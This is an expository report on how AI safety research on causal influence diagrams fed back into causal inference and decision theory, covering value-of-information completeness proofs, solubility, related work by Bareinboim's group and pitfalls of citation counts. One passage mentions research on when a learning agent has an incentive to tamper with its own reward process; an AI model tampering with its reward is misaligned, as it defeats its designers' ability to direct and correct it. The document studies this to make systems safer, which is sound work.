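# What AI safety research gave back to causal inference, game theory and inverse reinforcement learning

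## Background: the three fields and what counts as acceptance

AI safety research studies how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, including harm a capable system might cause by pursuing goals its designers never intended. Some of this work is mathematical and uses tools from other fields. Causal inference provided graphs of cause and effect, game theory provided an account of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, and inverse reinforcement learning provided methods for inferring what an agent wants from its behavior. Safety researchers used these tools to prove new theorems, but the older fields did not necessarily use those theorems.

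A result counts as safety-motivated when its authors state, in the paper or in their research programme, that they sought it to make AI systems safer. The label describes only their motive. The result can apply to any decision-maker, whether a person or a robot, so other fields might have a use for it.

### Causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes and independent random noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a directed graph.

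*Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical AI safety research), uses the example of Mr Jones, whose grass depends on the weather. It rains on half of all days, and the forecast is right four times in five (both numbers are invented for illustration). Mr Jones waters his lawn when the forecast is dry. The grass is green if it rains or if he waters it.

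Seeing a forecast of rain raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8. Forcing the newspaper to print "rain" leaves the probability at 0.5, because this intervention replaces the forecast's function with a constant and does not change the weather's function. According to the post, information can flow both ways along a causal arrow, but influence flows only forward. A counterfactual keeps the noise of one particular day and changes one function. Suppose the forecast wrongly predicted rain, so Mr Jones did not water the grass and it turned brown. If the forecast that day had been for dry weather, he would have watered the grass and it would have been green.

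An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph with chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) derives one from a structural causal model by leaving the decision's function unspecified. The paper calls this a causal influence diagram because its arrows represent causal effects. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before choosing, and the agent chooses the function that gives the highest expected utility.

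Suppose Mr Jones no longer follows a watering rule and decides each day whether to water. Green grass adds 10 to his utility and watering subtracts 4. He hears the weather forecast on the radio, and he also sees each morning whether the newspaper has arrived, which is unrelated to the weather. Without the forecast, his best plan is to water every day, for a utility of 6, since never watering yields 5 on average. With the forecast, he waters only when it predicts a dry day. His utility then averages 8 after a forecast of rain and 6 after a forecast of dry weather, or 7 overall. The gain of 1 is the forecast's value of information. Researchers call an observation material if this value is positive, so the forecast is material and the newspaper's arrival, which has a value of 0, is not.

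One can read the newspaper's uselessness off the graph, without any numbers, by a rule called d-separation. The rule looks at every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and at a set *Z* of variables whose values are already known. *Z* blocks a path in either of two cases:

- The path runs through a member of *Z* at the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C).
- The path runs through a collider (A → B ← C), and neither B nor anything downstream of B belongs to *Z*.

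Colliders behave differently from other variables on a path because learning a common effect makes its two unrelated causes informative about each other. For example, if the grass is green and Mr Jones did not water it, it must have rained. When a set of variables *Z* blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, so they are independent given *Z* in every model with that graph.

To test the newspaper, let *Z* contain the watering decision and the forecast. One path runs from the newspaper through the watering decision to the lawn, and the known decision blocks it. Another runs from the newspaper through the watering decision, the forecast and the weather to the lawn. The decision is a collider on this path, so knowing it leaves the path open there, but the known forecast blocks it. The newspaper therefore adds nothing to what Mr Jones already knows about his utility. To test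 the forecast, let *Z* contain the decision and the newspaper. The path from the forecast through the weather to the lawn then stays open.

### Soundness and completeness

A graphical criterion is a test that uses only the graph to decide whether any model with that graph can have a given property. The criterion is sound if it never rules the property out when some model with that graph has it, and complete if it always rules the property out when no such model does.

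A graph with three nodes is enough to show the difference between a property and the criterion for it. Let *X* be an observation, *D* a decision the agent makes after seeing *X*, and *U* the utility. The property is that *X* is material, and the criterion rules this out if *D* d-separates *X* from *U*.

In the graph *X* → *D* → *U*, the criterion rules out any value in observing *X*. This is correct for every choice of functions and probabilities, because *U* depends only on *D* and on noise unrelated to *X*, so the same decision is best whatever *X* is. A soundness proof gives this kind of argument for all graphs at once.

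With an added arrow from *X* to *U*, the criterion no longer rules value out. The criterion is complete only if *X* is material in at least one model with this graph. For example, *X* could be the result of a fair coin toss and *D* a guess at that result, with *U* equal to 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the best expected utility from 1/2 to 1. A completeness proof has to construct such a model for every graph where the criterion does not rule value out. *X* can still be immaterial in other models with the same graph, for instance when *U* depends on *X* too weakly ever to change the best decision.

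Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a test can be sound by never ruling anything out or complete by ruling everything out. The criterion for value of information was already well known when *Agent Incentives* appeared. The paper's new theorem was that this criterion is complete for problems with a single decision.

### Games and inferred rewards

Game theory studies decision-makers whose choices affect one another. Suppose a village has one bakery and a newcomer is thinking of opening a second. If she stays away, she gets 0 and the established baker gets 2. If she opens, he can share the market, which gives each 1, or start a price war, which gives each −1.

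A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This game has two, leaving aside strategies that involve chance. In one, the newcomer opens and the baker shares. In the other, she stays away because he plans a price war if she opens. The second is an equilibrium because he never has to carry out the threat. A price war would hurt him too, and game theorists have devised equilibrium refinements to discard equilibria that rest on such threats. The game can also be drawn as a multi-agent influence diagram, with a decision node and a utility node for each baker. If the arrows are causal, the diagram is a causal game.

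Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. The model consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from given behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible.

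A park has one bench in the sun and one in the shade, and every minute a visitor either stays put or changes benches. An observer sees her leave the sun for the shade and remain there. Suppose the reward is 1 for each minute in the shade and 0 in the sun, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Staying in the shade forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the sunny bench, moving to the shade is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and staying forever is worth 0, so this reward explains what she did. Rewards of 10 and 9 would explain it equally well, as would any pair with the larger number for the shade. The inference also needs a behavioural model, a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. Here the rule is that she acts optimally. If she reliably chose the worst option instead, the same movements would mean that she prefers the sun.

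### Why safety researchers chose these tools

Safety researchers wanted a way to ask what a trained system is motivated to observe, influence or pursue, because such a system does not come with a readable list of its aims. Value of information addresses the first of these. For the second, the post *Incentives from a causal perspective* uses the value of control, the gain an agent could get from setting a variable itself, because it reveals which variables the agent would influence if it could. One such variable is the agent's own reward signal. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, uses causal influence diagrams to study when a learning agent has a reason to tamper with the process that rewards it. Inverse reinforcement learning bears on what an agent pursues, and game theory applies when there is more than one agent, or an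 agent and a human overseer. Graphs suit the purpose because an engineer often knows which variables a system can see and affect long before anyone knows the exact functions relating them.

Much of the causal work came from one group of researchers. According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded a working group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models and apply the results to AI safety. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues present the causal view of agency as a set of conceptual tools for the questions that advanced AI will raise for society. By the group's own account, then, safety motivated its results, and a later paper by one of its members is not evidence that an outsider found the earlier ones useful.

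### Grades of acceptance

Publication in a field's own venue shows that the field's reviewers found the work sound and interesting enough to publish. *Agent Incentives* appeared at AAAI, a large conference for all of artificial intelligence, under the keyword "Safety, Robustness & Trustworthiness". This shows acceptance by mainstream AI, but it is weak evidence that specialists in causal inference accept the work. A paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) is stronger evidence, because UAI has long published research on graphical models. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning papers, lists a 2023 UAI paper by Carey and Everitt on definitions of human control.

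Outside use is much stronger evidence of acceptance than a passing citation, which shows only that somebody knew of the paper. Outside use means that researchers with no tie to the original group or to AI safety have a result that depends on one of the paper's definitions, theorems or tools.

When researchers in the older field independently prove a theorem that AI safety researchers have also proved, the question evidently mattered to the older field, but that field did not borrow the answer from safety research.

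Joint work with established specialists shows that they thought a problem was worth their time. The same bibliography lists a 2024 paper on the value of information by Carey with Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans, who both work on causal graphical models. *Ryan Carey*, a profile page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), describes him as a doctoral student in statistics with Evans. This example therefore calls for some caution, because a supervisor has reasons to collaborate that other specialists don't.

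Coverage in surveys and textbooks usually comes late and is strong evidence of acceptance, because their authors decide what newcomers to the field should know. Teaching by the originators is weaker evidence. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), a tutorial at UAI, reached the right audience, but all three presenters belonged to the group whose work they taught.

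### Why citation counts settle little

In April 2026 OpenAlex, a free bibliographic database, listed 2 citations for *Agent Incentives*, far fewer than other indexes did. Scopus, a commercial index, lists 50 for *Reward tampering*, an article with the same first author. Comparing these two figures directly would make it seem that *Reward tampering* had an audience and *Agent Incentives* had almost none.

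Part of the trouble affects OpenAlex as a whole. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found that 64% of its 271.3 million records had no references, and that OpenAlex drops any reference to a document it does not index. They also report a comparison by Culbert and colleagues of 16.8 million recent publications that OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus all cover. OpenAlex held 586 million references for these publications, against 725 million in Web of Science and 727 million in Scopus. A shortfall of about a fifth would reduce a count of 50 citations to 40, but not to 2.

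A fault in the individual record is more likely. Nathan (2026), in *Issue Report*, described a very similar case, in which OpenAlex classed a 2021 journal article as a preprint and credited it with 2 citations, when Scopus and Crossref had 23 and Google Scholar had 27. Another user guessed that OpenAlex had created the record from the preprint and never properly updated it. *Agent Incentives* also exists both as a preprint and as a conference paper with its own identifier, so its citations may well be attached to a different record.

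The November 2025 rebuild of the database may also have contributed. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared snapshots from before and after the rebuild and found that the number of records from 2018 to 2024 with a conference as their source had fallen by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million, even as references in journal articles increased. A conference paper from 2021 belongs to the affected group, but nobody has confirmed either explanation for this paper.

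Counts can also be too high. *Indexed articles are missing from the database* (Bal, 2026) reported references that did not lead to any work, and Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University checked the works concerned. Of the 875 he could compare, only about 60 had the same number of references in OpenAlex as in Crossref or Web of Science. The rate for the whole database is surely better, since Bal had picked these works because of their faults. The errors were odd. For example, an article with 12 references had 14 in OpenAlex, several of them reviews of the books it cited.

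The gaps are also uneven. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found more missing references in articles from less prestigious institutions and lower-impact journals. A paper cited mostly by such articles will therefore lose more of its citations than one cited mostly in famous journals. OpenAlex is more reliable over large numbers of papers, and Borrego and Urbano cite a study that judged it suitable for citation analysis in most fields. But tracking whether a few theorems were taken up depends on individual records, where a single missing reference can change the result.

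The main difficulty would remain even with a perfect index, because a citation count doesn't show who cited a theorem or why. Fifty citations may come from the authors' own colleagues or from strangers whose proofs rely on the theorem. Somebody has to open the citing papers to check who wrote them and how they used the result.

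## Proving the value-of-information criterion complete for one decision

The completeness theorem in *Agent Incentives* concerns which facts are worth learning before a decision, a question that decision analysts had studied for half a century. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966. Influence diagrams later let analysts pose the question in terms of a graph. In 1998 Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon used d-separation to find observations that a decision-maker can safely ignore. Their method allowed several decisions but only one utility node.

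*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), the preprint that first stated the theorem, traces the work that followed. Around the same time, Ross Shachter showed that his Bayes-ball algorithm, which follows an imaginary ball from node to node, could also find observations that the decision-maker could ignore, although it sometimes missed one. In 2001 Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson proposed repeating the d-separation test. Each time it finds a useless observation, they delete that observation's arrow into the decision and test again. The order of the deletions doesn't affect the final graph.

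This earlier work mainly aimed to speed up computation. An agent with ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 situations to plan for, and removing three of the observations leaves 128. This purpose requires only soundness, because deleting a useful observation can lead to worse decisions, while keeping a useless one only wastes time. Everitt and colleagues wanted to predict what a system would be motivated to find out, including facts it had no access to. One of their examples is a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. They therefore needed to know whether the test flagged more variables than the graph justified.

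### The criterion and its soundness

Let *D* be the decision and *X* a variable the agent observes before making it. Only utility nodes downstream of *D* count, since the decision cannot change the others. Let *Z* contain *D* and every observation except *X*. By the criterion, *X* can be material only if it is d-connected to one of these utility nodes given *Z*, which means that *Z* leaves at least one path between them open. Researchers call such an observation requisite. To test an unobserved variable, one first adds an arrow from it to *D*. The variable must not be downstream of *D*, because the new arrow would then create a cycle.

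In an example from the preprint, an app recommends a daily calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. Fitness depends on the calories and on the user's physical activity, which the app cannot observe. It observes a step count, which depends on activity, and a noisy estimate of walking distance, which depends only on the step count. Every path from the distance estimate to fitness runs through the step count or the decision, and both are in *Z*, so the estimate is useless. The step count is requisite because the path from it through activity to fitness is open.

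Activity also passes the test, so the app would benefit from observing it. If the app could observe activity, the step count would become useless, because knowing the activity would block the path that made the step count informative. Whether an observation is requisite therefore depends on what else the agent can observe.

The soundness proof works by having an agent act as if it had seen something else. Suppose the app has an optimal policy that uses both the step count and the distance estimate. For each step count, we can choose one distance reading that can occur with it and have the app always act as if it had seen that reading. Once the step count and the decision are fixed, the distance estimate carries no information about fitness, so the recommendation that was best for the chosen reading is also best for every other reading. The app therefore loses nothing by ignoring the estimate.

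Discarding several useless observations at once takes more care. If two thermometers always agree, either one can be discarded, but discarding both loses the temperature. The graphical test keeps both because each has an open path to the temperature, and the test depends only on possible connections, not on the actual numbers. *Agent Incentives* covers the general case with the intersection property of d-separation, which guarantees that observations that fail the test individually can also be discarded together.

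### Why d-separation does not give completeness

d-separation has a completeness theorem of its own. Dan Geiger and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that if two variables are d-connected, some model with that graph makes them dependent. It is tempting to conclude that a requisite observation must be material in some model, but dependence is not enough for that.

Let *X* be a fair coin worth 0 or 1, let *D* be a choice between 0 and 1, and let the utility be *U* = *X* + *D*. The utility depends on *X*, and an agent that sees the coin can predict its utility exactly. But the best decision is *D* = 1 however the coin lands, so the agent gets 1.5 on average whether or not it sees the coin, and observing *X* has no value. An observation that reveals how widely the utility will vary, but nothing about its average, also has no value to an agent that maximises expected utility.

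Nielsen and Jensen encountered this problem in 1999 while studying when an analyst can solve an influence diagram by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. They gave a criterion for when a decision requires an observation. *Agent Incentives* identifies two faults in their treatment.

One fault is that Nielsen and Jensen's criterion takes all the observations as known, including *X* itself. Once *X* is known, there is nothing left to learn from it, so on a literal reading the criterion would dismiss every observation. For example, it would dismiss an applicant's high school as a predictor of university grades, even when the school affects the applicant's education, which affects the grades. This might be only a slip in notation.

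The proof is also flawed. Nielsen and Jensen argued that *X* is requisite if the probabilities of a relevant utility, given the decision and the observations, vary with *X*. This shows only that the utility depends on *X*. In *U* = *X* + *D*, for example, the utility depends on *X*, but observing *X* doesn't change the best choice of *D*. A valid proof has to show that observing *X* can raise the maximum expected utility.

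Everitt and colleagues had judged the earlier work more generously in 2019. They credited Nielsen and Jensen with a completeness proof, and doubted only whether a "required" node in that proof was always requisite in their own sense. They also credited Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, who in 2003 had a completeness result for the related question of when the strategy at one decision in a game affects the best strategy at another. The claim to have the first correct completeness proof for the value of information appeared in 2021, qualified by "to our knowledge".

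### Building a model in which the observation matters

The coin-guessing game from the background section is the simplest model in which a requisite observation is material. Seeing the coin raises the agent's expected utility from 1/2 to 1, because the right decision depends on *X*, unlike in the model where *U* = *X* + *D*. The proof builds a version of this game into every graph that passes the test.

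This is easy when the open path contains no collider. Suppose a hidden variable *S* affects both *X* and the utility, as activity affects both the step count and fitness. Let *S* be a fair coin flip, let *X* copy it, and let the utility be 1 if *D* matches *S* and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees *X* can always match *S*, but without *X* it can match *S* only half the time on average.

A collider makes the problem harder, because *X* may then be independent of the coin that the agent has to guess. Take the path *X* → *O* ← *S* → *U*, where the agent observes *X* and *O* but not *S*. Let *X* and *S* be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let *O* be their exclusive-or, written *X* ⊕ *S*, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The agent earns 1 for guessing *S*. The four cases are equally likely:

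| *X* (observed) | *S* (hidden) | *O* = *X* ⊕ *S* (observed) | Agent's guess, *X* ⊕ *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The guess in the last column always equals *S*, so the agent earns 1. Without *X*, the agent sees only *O*, and for either value of *O* the hidden coin is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its expected utility falls to 1/2. It would do no better if it saw only *X*. This is a one-time pad, a cipher in which *O* is the encrypted message and *X* is the key.

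An open path can contain any number of colliders. The general construction handles them as follows:

1. Choose an open path from *X* to a utility node downstream of *D*. The arrows on this path point away from certain source variables, *S*₀, *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ, and meet at colliders *C*₁, …, *C*ₘ between them.
2. Toss an independent fair coin at each source. *X* is either *S*₀ itself or a copy of it.
3. Let each collider record whether the coins on its two sides agree, so that *C*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *S*ᵢ. The path is open, so each collider leads to something the agent observes, or is itself observed. The variables on the way pass the value along unchanged, and the agent sees it as *O*ᵢ.
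4. Pay the agent 1 if its decision matches the last coin, *S*ₘ.
5. Set every variable that plays no part in this to 0.

The agent combines everything it sees into *X* ⊕ *O*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *O*ₘ. In terms of the coins, this is *S*₀ ⊕ (*S*₀ ⊕ *S*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ (*S*ₘ₋₁ ⊕ *S*ₘ). Each coin except the last appears twice and cancels, which leaves *S*ₘ, so the agent always wins. Without *X*, the agent can tell only which neighbouring coins agree, and turning over every coin would leave the remaining observations unchanged. The last coin is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent wins half the time. So *X* is worth 1/2 in this model.

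*Agent Incentives* uses the values +1 and −1 and multiplies them, since the product of two signs also shows whether they agree. The utility is *S*ₘ × *D*, so the agent can expect 1 with the observation and 0 without it. This differs from the version above only in scale. The paper derives the result from its theorem on response incentives, a concept explained later.

Crossing paths could break the construction, because a variable that passes on one coin's value cannot also pass on another's. If the paths from two colliders to the agent's observations meet, the proof replaces the stretch of the chosen path between those colliders with a shorter one through the meeting point, which becomes a single new collider. Each replacement reduces the number of colliders, so the process must end. The chosen path must also meet a directed path from *D* to the utility, at the utility node if not earlier.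 Both paths can then follow the same arrows from there, and the variable where they meet compares the decision with the last coin.

The theorem guarantees one model in which *X* is material, and the construction is very artificial. The theorem does not show how often a requisite observation has value in practice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the criterion can overestimate incentives. They pointed to Christopher Meek's result that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models with a given graph, and thought it could probably be adapted to incentives.

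The example *U* = *X* + *D* counts against this for the value of information. *D* = 1 beats *D* = 0 by one point whichever way the coin lands. If every expected utility in the example changes by less than half a point, *D* = 1 is still the better choice and *X* still has no value. *X* therefore has no value across a region of models, whereas d-connected variables are independent only if the model's parameters have exactly the right values. An engineer can rely on the criterion when it rules out value for a variable, but a variable that it doesn't rule out may still have no value in the system at hand.

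### Did Bareinboim's group find the theorem independently?

In a footnote, *Agent Incentives* credits two papers with independently discovering the completeness result after the 2019 preprint went online. Elias Bareinboim, a causal inference specialist at Columbia University, co-wrote both papers, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. If the footnote is right, the theorem answered a question that causal inference researchers were asking for their own reasons. The two papers support a weaker conclusion, because neither of the theorems the footnote names is about the value of information.

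One of them is Theorem 2 of Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, a later copy of the 2020 paper. It concerns a learner that tries to match an expert's performance by watching the expert act, without seeing the reward. This is difficult because the expert may know things the learner does not. In their example, a drone films the speeds and positions of cars on a highway, but a driver also reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone cannot see. In a small model of this situation, the driver always earns a reward of 1, and a learner that copies the recorded behaviour averages 0.5.

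Theorem 2 gives a graphical test for whether a learner can imitate an expert. The test deletes the arrows leading out of the action, so that any path still connecting the action to the reward goes through the action's causes. The learner can match the expert in every model with the original graph exactly when some set of variables it observes blocks all these paths. The criterion is sound and complete, but only as a test of whether imitation is possible.

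The two proofs are much more alike than the two theorems. Zhang and colleagues also use fair coins and exclusive-or to show that imitation can fail. Each hidden coin affects the reward by two routes, and these effects cancel as long as the expert acts, so the expert always succeeds. A learner that replaces the expert's action breaks one of the routes and succeeds half the time.

A result very close to the value-of-information theorem follows from this proof. If the expert sees every observation, the learner sees all of them except *X*, and *X* is requisite, the proof gives a model in which the expert always succeeds and the learner succeeds half the time. The difference is the value of *X*. Zhang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. For a fact about the value of information that they need in the proof, they cite a textbook by Koller and Nir Friedman, and they cite no paper by Everitt.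 This is consistent with independent work on a related problem. These causal inference specialists used the older theory of the value of information without drawing on the safety researchers' addition to it.

The other theorem is Theorem 1 of Lee and Bareinboim's *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*. The paper studies an agent that can choose which variables to set and what to observe before setting each one. It calls the observations used for an action its contexts. According to the theorem, for a plan to contain no redundant action or context, each action must be able to affect the reward and, with the action removed from the graph, each of its contexts must be d-connected to the reward given its other contexts. For a single action, the condition on contexts is equivalent to the value-of-information criterion.

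The condition rests on a different property from materiality, however. Materiality compares the best the agent can do with an observation to the best it can do without it. Lee and Bareinboim call a plan non-redundant if some model has a policy for which removing any part changes the expected reward. The policy need not be good. When it loses a context, it still chooses each action as often as before, given the remaining contexts, rather than adapting to the loss.

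A small change to the earlier example shows how materiality differs from Lee and Bareinboim's definition. Let *U* = (1 + *X*) × *D*, with *X* again a fair coin and *D* either 0 or 1. Choosing *D* = 1 is always best and yields 1.5 on average, so *X* is immaterial. An agent with the poor policy of setting *D* equal to *X* gets 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. If it can no longer see *X* but still chooses *D* = 1 half the time, its average falls to 0.75. This loss matters under Lee and Bareinboim's definition but not under materiality.

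Proving that a plan is non-redundant therefore does not prove that an optimal agent would value each observation. Lee and Bareinboim point out that their first definition does not determine whether a context still matters once the agent has fully optimised its policy. They introduce a second notion, non-redundancy under optimality, which compares the best attainable rewards and so is much closer to materiality. They address this notion in Theorem 2, a result for several decisions, not in Theorem 1.

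Their second footnote also complicates the claim of independence. In it, Lee and Bareinboim say that others had recently used the condition on contexts for single decisions, and they cite two preprints, the one from 2019 by Everitt and colleagues and *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) by Carey, Langlois, Everitt and Legg. They therefore knew of the safety group's work by the time they published, though they may still have found the condition on their own and learned of the preprints afterwards.

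The published reviews on the NeurIPS page for *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020) do not show when that happened. One of the four reviewers asked the authors to add several references on causal inference, including a 1986 paper by James Robins that is in the final bibliography, so the authors probably revised their references after review. None of the reviewers mentioned the safety preprints or the value of information. The footnote could have been in the submitted version, or the authors could have added it later without being asked.

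The preprint has priority over both papers because it stated the theorem a year before they appeared. The footnote is evidence of acceptance, since specialists acknowledge in it that safety researchers had already used the same graphical condition, but it does not show that Lee and Bareinboim's own results depend on the preprint. Lee later worked directly with Carey and Evans on their 2024 paper about the value of information.

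## Extending the criterion to several decisions

The completeness theorem in *Agent Incentives* covers an agent that makes one decision, but a reinforcement learning agent may make thousands in one run. Nilsson and Lauritzen had proved that their repeated d-separation tests are sound for many problems with several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gave the first proof that the tests are also complete for a large class of graphs.

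### Why the single-decision proof fails

The proof for one decision builds a model in which the agent has to match a hidden coin and can do so only by using the observation in question. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt use a graph with two decisions, *D*₁ and *D*₂, to show how this construction fails. The agent observes a fair coin *X* at both decisions. *D*₁ influences something the agent observes at *D*₂, and *D*₂ affects the utility directly. We want to know whether observing *X* can be valuable for *D*₁.

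The old recipe sets the utility to 1 if the value that reaches it equals *X*. The agent can get this by copying the coin at *D*₁ and passing the copy on at *D*₂. But it can also ignore *D*₁ and copy the coin at *D*₂, so it gets 1 whether or not *D*₁ sees the coin. The recipe fails because it assumes that *D*₂ passes on the signal from *D*₁, when the agent can choose any rule at *D*₂.

We can repair the model by adding a second task that gives the agent a reason to pass along the choice made at *D*₁. An agent with limited memory is in the same position as two partners who share their winnings but don't see all the same things, so we can describe the repaired model as a game for two people. Two lockers, numbered 0 and 1, each hold a card that is red or black with equal probability. Anna sees a coin that shows 0 or 1, then opens one locker. Ben sees the coin, the number of the open locker and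 the card inside it. He then names a locker and a colour. The partners get one point if the locker he names matches the coin's number, and another if he gives the right colour for that locker.

Ben can be sure of a colour only for the locker that Anna opened, so she must open the one that matches the coin to guarantee both points. If she can't see the coin, she opens the wrong locker half the time. Ben's best reply is then to name the other locker and guess its colour, which earns 1.5 points on average. The partners' overall average falls from 2 to 1.75, so seeing the coin is worth 0.25 points to Anna.

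### Solubility

The new theorem applies to soluble graphs. A graph is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose each one optimally without knowing the rules used for the earlier ones. A rule is a function from what the agent observes at a decision to what it does. The locker game is soluble because Ben can see which locker is open and what is in it, and Anna's reason for opening that locker doesn't affect his best choice.

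If the lockers had no numbers, Ben would see a card without knowing which locker it came from. This version of the game is insoluble because he could use the card only if he knew Anna's rule, for instance that she always opens the locker that matches the coin.

d-separation gives a formal test. We add to every decision an extra parent that stands for its rule. The graph is soluble if, for some order of the decisions, each decision together with its observations d-separates the rules of all earlier decisions from the utilities it can affect. In the original game, the path from Anna's rule through her choice meets the locker number, which Ben sees, and the path that turns back through the coin is blocked because he sees the coin as well.

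Decision analysts have often assumed that an agent remembers everything it has seen and done. Every problem that meets this assumption is soluble, but solubility is a weaker requirement because it lets the agent forget whatever no longer matters. Milch and Koller call solubility "sufficient recall".

### Deleting useless links

With several decisions, Nilsson and Lauritzen's procedure must repeat its test after each deletion, because deleting an arrow into one decision can make an observation useless for another.

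Suppose we take the cards out of the lockers and award one point if Ben names the number on the coin. Anna's view of the coin passes the test at first, because the coin affects the payoff and she seems able to influence the payoff through Ben. Ben can see the coin himself, though, so the locker number is useless to him and we delete the arrow from it to his decision. Anna's choice then affects nothing, so in the next round we also delete the arrow from the coin to her decision. If we leave the cards in the lockers, we don't delete any arrows.

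Nilsson and Lauritzen had proved that if an observation's arrow disappears, the observation has no value in any model with the original graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for chance nodes in soluble graphs. If the arrow from a chance node to a decision survives, the observation has positive value for that decision in at least one model with that graph. The theorem also covers unobserved variables, provided the graph remains soluble when we add an arrow from the variable to the decision.

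The theorem excludes arrows from one decision to a later one, because the test is incomplete for them. Suppose someone chooses a restaurant on Monday and another on Tuesday, and cares only about how well the two choices go together. The graph is *D*₁ → *D*₂ → *U* with another arrow from *D*₁ to *U*. Monday's choice passes the test as an observation for Tuesday's, since it affects the utility. But the diner can choose the best pair of restaurants in advance, so remembering Monday's choice has no value in any model with this graph.

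Van Merwijk and colleagues applied the criterion to a model by Milli and colleagues (2017), in which a human suggests an action at every step and an AI system decides what to do. The criterion removes none of the model's arrows, so each suggestion can be valuable to the system. This result makes precise Milli and colleagues' claim that such a system can learn about its reward from the human's orders. Van Merwijk and colleagues also added the criterion to PyCID, an open-source library for causal influence diagrams, whose earlier version handled only one decision.

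### Trees of systems and homomorphisms

For an observation *X* of a decision *D*, the proof begins with the same paths as the single-decision proof. A control path leads from *D* to a utility, an information path connects *X* to that utility, and observation paths lead from the colliders on the information path back to *D*. Van Merwijk and colleagues call these paths together a system.

If one of these paths runs through another decision, the agent needs a reason to pass the signal on there. That decision therefore gets its own system, whose paths may run through more decisions. These systems form a tree with the original observation at its root. In the locker game, the root system concerns Anna's observation of the coin, and its control path runs through Ben. The second system concerns Ben's observation of the locker number, and in it Ben gets a reward for naming the locker Anna opened.

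A variable may have a part in several systems and so have to carry several signals at once. The proof handles this by making copies of it, one for each part. A homomorphism of influence diagrams is a map from the new graph back to the original that sends every copy to the variable it came from. It must meet four conditions:

- Chance nodes map to chance nodes, decisions to decisions and utilities to utilities.
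- An arrow in the new graph maps to an arrow in the original, or else its two ends map to the same variable.
- Every arrow into a decision in the original has all its counterparts in the new graph.
- Two decisions may map to the same decision only if an arrow connects them.

The last two conditions ensure that decisions have the same information in both graphs, so policies correspond one to one. We can then build a model on the new graph and transport it back to the original by letting each original variable hold the list of its copies' values and making each original utility the sum of its copies. If an observation has positive value in the new model, it also has positive value in the transported one.

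The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a system for *X* and *D*, then one for every observation link on its paths, and continue until every such link in the tree has a system.
2. Copy the variables so that each copy has one place in the tree.
3. If an information path starts with an arrow into its observation, copy that observation so that the path starts with an outgoing arrow instead.
4. Delete arrows that no system uses, except arrows into decisions. Deleting those would hide information that the agent has in the original problem and might use to manage without *X*.
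5. Assign hidden bits and payoffs to each system, much as in the locker game.
6. Solve the model backwards. The last decision has to copy its observation to earn its full payoff, so the decision before it must do the same, and eventually *D* has to copy *X*.

Solubility permits the last step because it ensures that the best rule for a later decision doesn't depend on the rules chosen earlier. The proof also has to show that *D* can't copy *X* without observing it. This follows from a lemma showing that observing variables from systems higher in the tree gives a decision no additional information about the hidden bits in its own system.

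### Lee and Bareinboim's criterion for insoluble graphs

Lee and Bareinboim define a mixed policy scope as a list of the variables the agent will set, each paired with the contexts the agent will observe before setting it. Variables outside the list keep their natural mechanisms. The resulting graph replaces the existing arrows into each listed variable with arrows from its contexts, and it must not contain a cycle.

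In this framework, an agent can earn less reward by controlling more variables. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, the agent sees a fair coin *C* and can set two variables, *A* and *B*. The reward is 1 if *C* is 1 or if *B* matches a second, hidden coin, and 0 otherwise. If the agent leaves *B* alone, *B* matches the hidden coin whenever *A* equals *C*, which happens four times in five if the agent leaves *A* alone too. An agent that sets both variables has to guess the hidden coin and averages 0.75, less than the 0.9 it would average by doing nothing. If it sets only *A*, making it equal to *C*, it always gets 1.

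Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which a group of decisions can drop a group of contexts without lowering the best attainable reward. It also applies to insoluble graphs, and it can identify useless contexts that repeated d-separation tests miss.

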